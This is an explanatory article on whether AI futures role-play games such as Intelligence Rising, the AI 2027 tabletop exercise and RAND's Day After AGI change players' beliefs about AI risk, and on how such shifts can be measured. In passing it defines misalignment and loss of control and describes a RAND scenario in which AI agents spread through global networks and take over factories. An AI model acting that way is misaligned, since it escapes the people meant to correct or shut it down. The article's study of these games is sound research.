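# Measured shifts in AI risk beliefs among players of strategic AI futures games

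## AI futures games and the beliefs they may change

An AI futures game is a role-play in which teams act as governments, AI companies or the AI systems themselves and work through an imagined course of AI development. A facilitator runs the session, decides the results of the players' actions and narrates them. In most of these games, the players have to decide what to do as developers get close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all intellectual work at human level or better. The format comes from military wargames, which date from late eighteenth-century Prussia, and related exercises are used to teach business, medicine and politics.

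Groups in Britain and the United States have run strategic AI futures games since about 2017 for AI researchers, officials, students and journalists. Organizers often say that playing changes how people see the risks of AI. Most of the evidence for that claim is anecdotal, such as facilitators' impressions, players' remarks at the end of a session and personal accounts. Judging the claim requires some knowledge of what players experience in those few hours and whether the organizers were trying to change their minds.

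### The course of a game

Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game they had tried at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants. In their eight-player version, two people play the Chinese president and defense minister, two play the US president and secretary of defense, and the other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Tencent and Alphabet.

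Play starts with a briefing, in which players receive sheets describing their organization and character. In looser versions, the facilitator may spend 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand to develop the role. Players should pursue the role's goals and stay realistic without being timid. As a rule of thumb, about one in ten of a player's actions should be one the player thinks has only a 10 percent chance of happening in reality.

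A game usually lasts four to eight turns, each covering one or two years of simulated time. In every turn, the players negotiate and then choose their actions, some public and some secret. A government can regulate AI products, break up a tech company or order a cyberattack. A company can poach a rival's researchers, or sign a safety treaty and secretly break it. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a more structured successor, Intelligence Rising. In that game, each team gets only two policy actions a turn and divides its research effort among technologies, with earlier advances unlocking later ones. All teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen.

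The facilitator then determines the results of the teams' actions. Dice settle some outcomes. In the eight-player version, a team rolls one die for each unit of research talent it put into a project. The facilitator decides the others, because no rulebook can cover everything that might follow from an event such as the US government trying to nationalize an AI company. The facilitator tells teams privately what their secret actions achieved and opens the next turn with a public "world update". Avin and colleagues write that results in their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's own model of the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who drew on 43 games run by three facilitators, acknowledge that the same three people had helped design the game and pushed its stories in particular directions, both openly and implicitly. So a player who comes away impressed by how badly an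 AI race can go is responding partly to the facilitator's view of AI races.

The games end in different ways. In Intelligence Rising, a team that is ready to deploy the most advanced kind of AI typically rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and one unsafe system gives every player a bad ending. An earlier, unstructured game in Cambridge stopped in the game year 2035. Unemployment was 17.1 percent, but a universal basic income kept the population fairly content. China was preparing a small city on Mars, and there were reports of a new AGI that sources were 25 to 75 percent confident was safe.

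After the game ends, players leave their roles and discuss what they took from it in a debrief. The facilitator reveals whatever was still secret. The players judge how well their side met its own goals and say what surprised them and which rulings they thought were wrong. Avin and colleagues also use the debrief to warn players that the game assumed fast technical progress, which is far from certain. Much of what organizers know about how players changed their minds comes from these conversations.

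### Intelligence Rising, AI 2027 and the Day After

Intelligence Rising grew out of role-plays that Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), began developing after he took part in a three-person game at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen it since 2022. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, a session lasts about four hours and has four to twelve players. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators, told Axios for *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the team had spent a lot of time on a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work", although an abbreviated game of about three hours exists. CSER says the game is meant to make "radically transformative AI", its term for AI that could change most of life irreversibly, and the associated risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy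 teams and students of AI governance. That purpose is the most relevant here, but CSER also wants to pass on lessons from AI governance research and study how these audiences think. Volunteers also run homemade versions; *agi development role playing game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives instructions for one with 8 to 20 players and five rounds, each covering three years.

The AI 2027 tabletop exercise comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation of a crisis, with a facilitator and players around a table. This one takes four hours and 8 to 14 people, and the organizers have run it more than 30 times. Players have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts partway through the scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues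 (2025) published as *AI 2027*, in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says that the exercise has helped to inform its own thinking about how AGI might go, and that many participants found the same. Local groups adapt the exercise. In the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the story starts in January 2028, some players play the AIs, and the facilitator is called "Reality".

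RAND, an American policy research organization, runs the Day After AGI exercises, which resemble a meeting more than a board game. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe two-hour exercises with two turns and 10 to 16 participants. RAND selects the participants for their careers and knowledge, and they need no preparation. In the four runs the report covers, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a crisis 12 to 18 months away. The facilitator played the National Security Advisor, and notetakers recorded the discussion. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn which issues participants tried to make sense of, which capabilities they wished they had, and which response plans they thought should be written in advance. In 2025, Rich Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and described the program's goal as "not prediction but preparedness".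 The series has kept growing, and a later report with the same main title (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption alone.

### Teaching players or learning from them

Organizers of teaching games want to change players' ideas, while organizers of games that gather expert judgment want to use players' judgment to inform readers of the after-action report, the organizers' written account of what players did, said and recommended. It therefore makes sense to hold only the organizers of teaching games to account for whether players' beliefs changed.

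Intelligence Rising is the clearest example of a teaching game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes" and say it has two purposes, to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. They also set technical progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. The designers therefore wanted to shift beliefs toward faster progress. A player who arrived certain that transformative AI was two years off and left with doubts might have learned something, but would not have shifted in that direction.

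RAND's exercises mostly examine what policy professionals recommend when they face an AI emergency. Near the end, the facilitator asks participants to look back at their first responses, but the question is about their strategy in the crisis, not how likely such a crisis is or when it might come. An after-action report can therefore leave out changes in belief without failing at its purpose.

In practice, the line between teaching players and gathering information from them is blurry. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page describes hundreds of simulations meant to "prepare policymakers" and others for disruption from advanced AI, which sounds much like teaching. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same Day After method with 15 to 20 senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France.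 They wanted to help the officials engage with emerging AI risks, but they also published findings from the sessions. The AI 2027 exercise is harder to classify. Its organizers mention their own thinking first and the participants' second, and the scenario drew on earlier wargames, so the forecasters meant to do at least some of the learning. In an exercise designed to gather information, a shift in players' beliefs would be a side effect. It could still be real, and among senior officials it could matter more than the same shift among students.

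### Risk perception, timelines and policy preferences

"Beliefs about AI risk" covers at least three things, and a game could move one of them and leave the others alone.

Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person judges harm from AI to be, including extinction or loss of human control. A survey question might read: "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future?" Questions like this involve two concepts, misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Loss of control means people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system, as in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, where AI agents spread through computer networks worldwide and start taking over factories.

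A player can also leave more frightened for reasons that have little to do with either idea. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe games in which the side that was losing the race attacked to stop the leader. A player who saw this might now worry a great deal about war between the United States and China, but no more than before about misaligned AI. A question about how "worried" a person is would not separate these two concerns.

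Timelines are a person's estimates of when given AI capabilities will arrive. A suitable question is "By what year do you think there is a 50 percent chance that AI can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people?" The question needs to describe the capability because, as Smith and colleagues note, experts do not agree on what AGI is, so players asked only about "AGI" may have different things in mind. A person's most likely year for AGI can also differ from their median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, while their medians were somewhat later. Two players with identical views could give different years if one reports the most likely year and the other the median. A player may also keep the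 same median but become much less sure of it, and asking for one year would not reveal that change.

Policy preferences are beliefs about what governments or companies should do. Researchers could ask players, for example, whether governments should require AI companies to get approval from outside inspectors before they train more powerful systems, with answers ranging from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support." These preferences need not follow from the other two kinds of belief. A player who thinks AGI is close and dangerous may want a treaty with China, or may want the United States to build it first. Watching an agreement collapse in the game may also convince a player that treaties without inspections are useless, even if their estimate of the danger has not changed.

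### Behavior in play, claimed change and measured change

Accounts of these games often conflate three claims: that players behaved differently as the game went on, that they say the game changed them, and that they changed their answers to the same question.

Players' behavior during a game is the easiest thing to observe but the weakest evidence of what they believe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players' concerns move over a typical game from data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms to catastrophic risks. But the AI in the game gets more powerful every turn, so players responding only to the game would show the same pattern, whatever they thought about the real world. The researchers also found that no team in the games they studied chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost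 every game and many players had backgrounds in which those concerns are well known. These players were acting as companies in a race, so their choices are poor evidence that they had stopped believing in the danger.

Players' own statements about what they believe or how they changed are self-reports, but claims of change often come from somebody else. The AI Futures Project says that many participants found the exercise helpful, but this is the organizer's summary and doesn't specify what the participants now think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible", and they label this and related remarks as facilitators' impressions from talking with players during and just after games.

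Measuring a change in beliefs requires a pre/post survey, with the same questions before and after an event, and matched respondents, whose two sets of answers researchers can link. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), for example, compared the answers of 89 matched participants at a Harvard event that was not a game. Their average estimate of the probability of AI existential risk rose by 6 percentage points, although 54 of them gave the same answer both times. CSER says that it surveys Intelligence Rising participants before and after play, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a separate publication based on surveys and interviews. As of December 2026, no such results seem to have been published for Intelligence Rising or any other AGI strategy game.

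## How playing a game can move a belief

A four-hour game exposes players to several influences, which may shift their beliefs in different directions. A player might expect AGI sooner after working through a route to it, feel less sure of the date after some surprising dice rolls, and lose faith in treaties after an ally breaks one. Some of these influences give players a reason to change their minds, but others would shift a belief whether or not it was true.

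### A path from today to AGI

People can struggle to take a very different future seriously if they can't picture how the world would get there. Avin and colleagues cite H. A. DeWeerd, a specialist in scenario writing, who found that readers tended to reject predictions that differed from their own but accepted equally surprising events once they had happened.

In a game, players work through a sequence of events instead of just hearing a prediction. In Intelligence Rising, they work their way up a four-level "technology tree" and deal with the products and problems that come with each level. The top level has two forms of radically transformative AI, a goal-driven agent that the designers call AGI and a comprehensive set of AI services. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that a concrete path like this often conveys the size and speed of possible changes better than abstract discussion. Following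 such a path should make players expect transformative AI sooner and be more confident that it is possible at all. It could also make them see more risk, since a person who thinks AGI is impossible has no reason to fear losing control of it.

Transformative AI is always achievable in the game, so players can't discover that research will never lead to it. A blockade of Taiwan's chip exports tends to slow research but not stop it, and a few games end before any team develops transformative AI.

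In 2019, Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately made AI advance faster in their game than they expected it to in reality. They did this partly for teaching and partly so that the geopolitical situation would stay fairly familiar throughout the game. They did not intend to convince players that this pace was accurate. Several years later, they found "to our chagrin" that it had been more accurate than the pace they had expected. The designers are judging their own game here, but they also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark results for 2024 and 2025.

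Someone who played in 2020 and came away expecting faster AI progress probably ended up closer to the truth than the designers were at the time. But the designers had picked the pace for its effect on players and for convenience, and didn't believe it themselves, so the player had absorbed an assumption that happened to be good. The same player could also have learned, for example, that companies can use AI to speed up AI research. That would still be a reason to expect fast progress after the player found out how the designers set the pace.

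A shift in timelines can therefore be learning, absorption of the designers' assumptions, or both, and asking players for a new date would not show which. Telling players how the designers chose the pace, and then measuring how much of the shift remains, would help. The warning about fast progress in Avin and colleagues' debrief is a step in this direction. Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) likewise stress in *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* that designers should explain the reasons for their assumptions so that participants learn appropriate lessons.

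### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Players might also expect AGI sooner simply because they spent an afternoon imagining it. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports a series of experiments with 877 people, who often judged how frequent or probable something was by how easily examples came to mind. This shortcut is usually sensible, because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it leads to systematic errors when something comes to mind easily for another reason.

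Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely than the others to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, a prestigious match after the regular season. But the effect did not appear in predictions of the team's record.

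Carroll also asked some of the students in both experiments to explain the outcome they had imagined. Earlier studies had suggested that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people come up with causes for it. But in Carroll's experiments, students who explained the outcome thought it about as likely as those who had only imagined it. As Kitzmann and Mistele note in *The Availability Heuristic*, the participants knew the scenarios were hypothetical. They learned nothing about the election from the exercise, and imagining a win could not have made both Carter and Ford more likely to become president.

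In a 1991 review of this kind of research, the psychologist Derek Koehler concluded that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. AI futures games fit this description because playing them requires people to treat the approach of AGI as real for hours.

These experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a game. Carroll's students imagined familiar kinds of events, and only one of the two football questions showed an effect. AGI is much less familiar and a game takes much longer, which could make the effect larger. But many players have already imagined AGI at length, so a game might add little.

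Playing a game could also make someone less worried about AI. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because finding so many examples was hard. A player who struggles to think of a believable way for an AI to escape human control might similarly leave less worried than before.

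Organizers could test for an imagination effect with the games they already run. Because the ending of Intelligence Rising usually depends on a dice roll, two groups can play very similar games and get opposite endings. If players leave more optimistic after a good roll than after a bad one, the ending has influenced them, even though a dice roll is no evidence about real AI.

### Playing a rival

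Playing a rival should mainly change what people think other governments and companies want, and therefore which policies they prefer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that role-playing fosters empathy and challenges simple stories about who should lead AI development. An American who plays the Chinese president and feels threatened by a US lead may come to see China's behavior as a response to pressure, and so become more interested in negotiating. But the same player might conclude that no Chinese leader would agree to stop, and leave more convinced that the United States has to win. It is therefore not obvious which way role-play will shift beliefs, unlike the effect of a fast technology tree.

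There is some evidence that people can learn from acting out a conflict. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked experts and novices to predict decisions in real conflicts. Both groups did badly when the researchers only told them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When participants acted out the roles with each other, their group decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. This is encouraging for AI futures games, but the researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, and nobody can yet do that for a game about a future race to AGI.

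Roles can also bias the people who play them. Avin and colleagues cite a study by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. Babcock and colleagues found that role-players interpreted their briefing material differently depending on which side they were on. So a player who spends four hours as the head of an AI company might leave with more trust in companies' safety promises, partly because they have been defending them.

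Players also learn about a rival from whoever is playing it. Players of Intelligence Rising have come mostly from the United States and Europe, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found many of them much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. Even the confident portrayals may not have been accurate, since US citizens, for instance, had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. Someone who watches two Europeans play the Chinese government may only be learning what Europeans think China wants.

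### Losing to other players

In a game, a player who proposes a treaty or a safety plan faces other players who have reasons to wreck it, while a participant in a discussion can propose the same plan and go home still believing in it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many participants learn humility about strategic planning when their good intentions conflict with other players' goals. This should make players less confident in their own proposals and shift their policy preferences toward measures that would have saved the plan.

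For example, teams in Intelligence Rising often steal AI models or research secrets from each other, and the victims may only find out near the end that they have lost their lead. That gives players who had never thought about the security of AI labs a reason to care about it. Teams may also agree to a treaty to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and the facilitator may then ask each team in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification, and usually at least one team with substantial research resources defects. That should make inspections look more important to players. But the facilitator's question also draws attention to cheating, so some of these defections may come from players who would not otherwise have thought of it.

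Defeat in a game doesn't always change minds. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, describes the Sigma games of the 1960s, in which American officials played out a war in Vietnam. The 1962 game pointed to a long war that American troops would find hard to leave, and later games reached much the same result with different players and designs. Yet the American teams kept to a similar strategy from one game to the next. Since the players changed, some individuals may well have learned from losing, but any lessons did not carry over to the next team. That matters if a game is meant to influence policy.

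### Dice, other players and the facilitator

Dice should make players less certain without moving their best guess very far. A player who expected AGI in 2035 might still say 2035 after the game but now think that 2029 and 2050 are both quite possible. Dice also affect how players perceive risk. Even when teams in Intelligence Rising have agreed to wait until they can verify with very high confidence that their AI is safe, the facilitator typically still asks for a roll. This shows players that careful preparation improves the odds without guaranteeing a good result. But the designers or the facilitator set those odds, as they also do in the AI 2027 exercise, where a dice roll settles the AI's goals. A player who leaves either game thinking that disaster is about as likely as it was in play has adopted their estimate.

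Talking with other players should move a player's beliefs toward whatever view is common in the group. Many groups came to Intelligence Rising through word of mouth, so participants tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy and AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied included some players with expert knowledge. A newcomer at such a game would mostly hear from people who took the risks seriously and would probably become more worried, though the same person might become less worried among skeptics. Role-play makes these conversations easier because players can raise ideas that might seem too speculative or controversial at work. Players representing AI companies also spend a fair amount of time trying to convince the government teams that AI safety matters.

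None of this persuasion depends on the game, though. To find out what the game adds, organizers would have to compare players with similar people who spent the same four hours talking. Players may also guess what the organizers hope to hear and answer accordingly, which is a demand effect.

The facilitator's rulings can shift any belief about AI toward the facilitator's own views. For example, when the US government team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalize an AI company, the facilitator makes the team pass an extra check, which might represent opposition in Congress or a lawsuit from the company. Chinese teams nationalize companies more easily. A player may conclude that the US government could not take over an AI lab even in an emergency. That conclusion may be right, but it comes from the facilitator and not from anything the players did.

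The game's rules can influence beliefs just as much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. They report that governments failed to keep up in most games and present this as a lesson for real policymakers. The players could have avoided this outcome, so their failure is some evidence about how people behave under pressure. But the designers decided how early a government had to act and how much damage followed if it didn't. A player who leaves the game favoring tougher regulation is responding to those design choices as well as to the other players' behavior.

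Avin and colleagues see the debrief as a crucial chance to challenge the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They also say it helps players internalize what they have learned. So if nobody in the room knows enough to question a bad ruling, the debrief could strengthen a belief that players formed from that ruling.

### The RAND argument over crisis games

Practitioners were arguing about whether games mislead their players long before anyone ran AI futures games. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones debated crisis games in a series of drafts circulated through RAND's internal mail, according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Analysts used these games during the Cold War to study confrontations such as those between the United States and the Soviet Union. Levine thought the issues were still relevant decades later, and RAND published the whole exchange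 as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

Levine worried that players would mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one, because the scenario they had played would feel more real than the possibilities they had not explored. Carroll's experiments, published 14 years later, support this concern. Levine also objected to what he called "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from current events, and "ersatz people", meaning players who differed from the leaders they were simulating. Finally, he thought people would use game results as evidence even when the results had no value as evidence. Readers would probably take a result for a policy conclusion if someone worded it like one.

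Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, defended the games because opposing teams misunderstand each other, bargain, bluff and make threats, which he argued a single person or a cooperating team could not reproduce. He defined a game as having at least two separate groups of decision-makers, neither of which knows everything the other is planning or deciding. He compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it already knows where the face is, so they have to show the picture to somebody else to learn how hard it is to find. Similarly, a strategist who thinks a warning is obvious may need an opponent to show them that it isn't.

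Jones answered the complaint about ersatz history by suggesting that designers start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, since disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus were likely to last for years. He did not claim this was a perfect way to plan for the future, but he said he knew of worse ones, such as refighting the last war.

Levine and Schelling could both be right, because a player may learn something true about how rivals misread each other and still leave overestimating how likely the crisis is. Schelling's argument therefore supports changes in what players believe about races and treaties, but it gives no reason to trust changes in their timelines or extinction estimates. Jones's defense is also weaker for AI than it was for the Cold War. The designers of Intelligence Rising took a similar approach when they sped up AI progress partly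 to keep the geopolitics familiar, but people disagree about how powerful future AI will be and when it will arrive.

### Synthetic experience

In *Why Wargaming Works*, Perla and McGrady (2011) argue that games are valuable because they are vivid. They argue that a game gives players "synthetic experience", which is closer to real life than a novel or film because players make decisions and deal with the consequences. Players suspend disbelief once when they take on their roles and again when they use those roles to create the story. Some of their emotions and some of their empathy for the people they played stay with them after the game. Perla and McGrady think this helps decision-makers prepare for crises, including ones that differ from the game.

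Their psychological explanation is not fully convincing. They say that people at first believe everything they read, then sort fact from fiction with a slower mental process that works harder when they need to act on the information. They also say that players believe a game more than readers believe a novel because players have to act on what happens in the game. But if having to act makes people check information more carefully, players might be more skeptical than readers.

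Perla and McGrady also describe an experiment in which students read about how George Washington became the first US president. All of the students knew that he had been the first president, but those who read a suspenseful version took longer to confirm it than those who read a plain account. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and a brief hesitation is far from a lasting change in belief.

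Their account does clarify which beliefs should change. They think people dismiss unlikely disasters too easily because preparing for them seems too expensive given the odds. In a game, players stop thinking about the odds and experience the consequences. This should make an AI catastrophe seem more serious to them and make them more willing to pay for preparation, even if they think a catastrophe is no more likely than before. Levine saw a danger in much the same feature of games. Someone who has never taken the possibility of losing control of AI seriously may need to imagine it vividly, but doing so would make someone who already overestimates the danger more mistaken.

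Perla and McGrady discuss real cases with mixed results. They credit the US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific. But a 2004 game by the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina. They also describe how Bill Clinton became alarmed about biological terrorism after reading Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*. The White House ran a wargame on the subject in March 1998, and Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The novel and the game came at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much the game contributed.

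Perla and McGrady warn that games can also give players false beliefs. Their main example is Dark Winter, a two-day game held in June 2001 about a smallpox attack. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and the other players included former governors and senior public health officials. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which made the outbreak almost impossible to stop. Perla and McGrady consider that rate far too high. Nunn later told Congress that the game had convinced him that "public health has become a national security issue" and that the country was unprepared. His conclusion may still have been sound, because the country could have been unprepared for a slower outbreak too. Perla and McGrady suggest that a smaller outbreak, among pregnant women for example, could have put the players under similar stress without misleading them about how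 easily smallpox spreads.

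## How a change of belief is measured

Sam Nunn told Congress what he believed after Dark Winter. A researcher would also need to know what he believed before the game to work out how far it had changed his mind. The most reliable way to measure a change is to ask players the same questions before and after the game. The next most reliable methods, in order, are a survey after the game that asks players to recall their earlier views, a structured interview, a comment in the debrief and the facilitator's impression. This order applies to detecting a change and estimating its size. An interview is usually better than a survey for learning why somebody changed their mind.

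### From matched surveys to facilitators' impressions

In a matched pre/post survey, players can write the same private code on both forms, so that researchers can subtract each person's first answer from the second without knowing any names. Without matching, the average can change simply because some players leave before the second survey. Suppose 12 players put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30 percent on average, and three who said 2 percent leave early. The average among the other nine is about 39 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

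Even a matched survey can't show what caused a change, whether it will last or whether players answered honestly. Players may also remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. To reduce this problem, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) used different but comparable questions on several topics in its two surveys and compared each participant's average answers. This works if the two sets of questions are equivalent, but it's hard to write a second version of "When will AGI arrive?" that means the same thing.

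A survey also misses any change it doesn't ask about. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) compares participants' answers before and after a wargame about manipulating social media. Their stated ethical positions did not change significantly, but after playing they expressed less guilt, shame and regret about deliberately spreading misinformation. A survey that asked only about ethical positions would have missed this. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalized AI simulations made two long-term risks feel closer to participants but changed their attitudes less reliably. An AI futures game could likewise make AGI feel more real to players without changing what they want governments to do.

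Organizers who did not survey players beforehand can still ask afterwards, "Before today, what probability would you have given?" Evaluators call this a retrospective pretest. Its main weakness is that players may misremember what they used to believe. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018), students rated how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, they read a one-sided text on the subject, rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. The ratings they recalled tended to be biased toward their current beliefs.

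Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman that looks more like a game. High school students discussed school busing for racial integration in small groups of people who agreed with each other, except for one person the researchers had planted to argue the opposite. The students moved toward the planted person's position, and afterwards remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than to what they had actually said.

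If players do the same, a recalled baseline will make a real change look too small. The error may be smaller after a four-hour game than after several weeks, especially if players had a definite number in mind that morning. But a recalled baseline can also make the change look too large. Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest* warns that participants may want to show that they learned something. Without a survey from before the game, nobody can tell which error is larger.

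Some surveys ask people directly whether they have changed. *Measuring Outcomes in Evaluations of Interventions to Prevent Youth Crime and Violence* calls these "transition questions". Respondents choose "more", "about the same" or "less", and those who report a change then say how large it was. When the questions are about beliefs, the answers rely on the same faulty memory. Players can also tell from the questions that the organizers are looking for a change. Wolfe and Williams point out that earlier studies got inconsistent results when they compared how much people thought their attitudes had changed with how much their answers had changed.

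In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every player the same prepared questions. A good interviewer can find out which moment in the game mattered, and whether a player who now expects AGI sooner learned about a mechanism or just absorbed the pace the designers set. The interviewer can also notice when a player has misunderstood a question. But a player interviewed only after the game has to rely on memory, and telling an interviewer in person that the game changed nothing is harder than ticking a box that says so.

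Debrief comments are weaker evidence because players volunteer them. If two of 12 players say that the game changed their minds, the other ten may agree or disagree. Players also speak in front of the facilitator and each other, so one enthusiastic comment can encourage more. Comments do show what some players thought, which can help researchers decide what to ask in a later survey.

A facilitator's impression is less direct, since the facilitator has to infer the player's belief from behavior and remarks, usually while also running the game. Facilitators may remember striking conversions better than they remember players who left unmoved, and many of them want the game to work. But unlike any single player, they see many groups and can notice recurring reactions. CSER lists facilitators' assessments as one of three ways it evaluates Intelligence Rising, along with surveys and observation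 during play.

### How large a shift has to be

With matched respondents, the arithmetic is simple. Researchers subtract each player's answer before the game from the answer after it, and the average of these differences is the mean shift. Its standard error, which indicates how much the mean would vary by chance from one group of players to another, is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how widely they are spread, and n is the number of players.

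Suppose 12 players estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after a game. Five raise their estimates, by 50, 35, 25, 20 and 10 percentage points. Five give the same answer both times, and two lower theirs, by 10 and 20 points. The mean estimate rises by about 9 points. The standard deviation of the changes is about 20 points, so the standard error is 20 / √12, or about 5.8 points.

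Researchers usually treat a shift as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large in fewer than 5 percent of cases. With 12 people, the mean shift must be about 2.2 standard errors, or roughly 13 points, so the 9-point rise falls short. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 22, so the game may have had a large effect or none.

Without matching each player's answers from before and after the game, the results would be even less precise. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points both before and after, and researchers could only compare the two averages, the standard error would be about 12 points. Matching helps because it removes the large, stable differences between people who always worry about AI and people who never do.

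Adding players also reduces the standard error, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many players, or 48 instead of 12, and even that assumes each player's shift is independent of the others'.

### Players in the same game are not independent

Players in the same game share a facilitator, a story and a debrief, and they spend hours persuading each other. If the dice produce a catastrophe, everybody sees it. Their beliefs will therefore tend to shift in similar ways, so a twelfth player adds less information than the first.

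Statisticians describe this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in players' shifts that comes from differences between games. If ρ is 0, players in the same game are no more alike than players in different games. If ρ is 1, everyone in a game shifts by the same amount, and surveying one player would be enough. With m players in each game, the variance of the mean shift is larger than it would be for independent people by a factor called the design effect:

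design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten games of 12 players with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2, or 3.2. The 120 players give about as much information as 120 / 3.2, or 38, independent people. If the standard deviation is again 20 points, the standard error is about 3.3 points instead of the 1.8 that the simple formula gives. A mean shift of 5 points could therefore easily be chance, even though the simple formula would make it appear statistically significant.

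The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But the formula implies that organizers gain more information by running more games than by adding players to each one. Twenty games of six players also involve 120 people, but at the same ρ they are equivalent to 60 independent people. With only ten games, no number of extra players could raise that equivalent above 50.

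A study of a single game has a more basic problem, because researchers can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of what happened in that session. Even a clear shift among the game's 12 players would only be evidence about that session. Games run by the same facilitator also resemble each other. Three people ran the 43 Intelligence Rising games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, so even a survey of every player could show little about how the game works when other people run it.

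### Percentage points and odds

Rises from 1 to 2 percent and from 50 to 51 percent are both one percentage point, but they are very different changes of belief. The difference is clearer in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 1 to 2 percent changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, which roughly doubles them. Going from 50 to 51 percent raises the odds by only 4 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent would have to move to about 67 percent to double their odds.

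Odds are the natural scale for measuring how strongly a game persuaded people. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor if they agree on how strong it is. Evidence that doubles the odds would move one player from 1 to 2 percent, another from 10 to 18 percent and a third from 90 to 95 percent. A researcher who measures the change in percentage points could conclude that the game barely affected the first player, even though all three responded to the evidence in the same way.

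Percentage points are still the better scale for some purposes. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster should care about its probability, and a one-point reduction is worth the same to it whether the probability starts at 5 percent or 50 percent. Odds are also awkward for players who answer 0 or 100 percent, because no finite amount of evidence could move them from those answers. It is safest to report each player's two answers, or at least the results on both scales.

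### Means, medians and extreme answers

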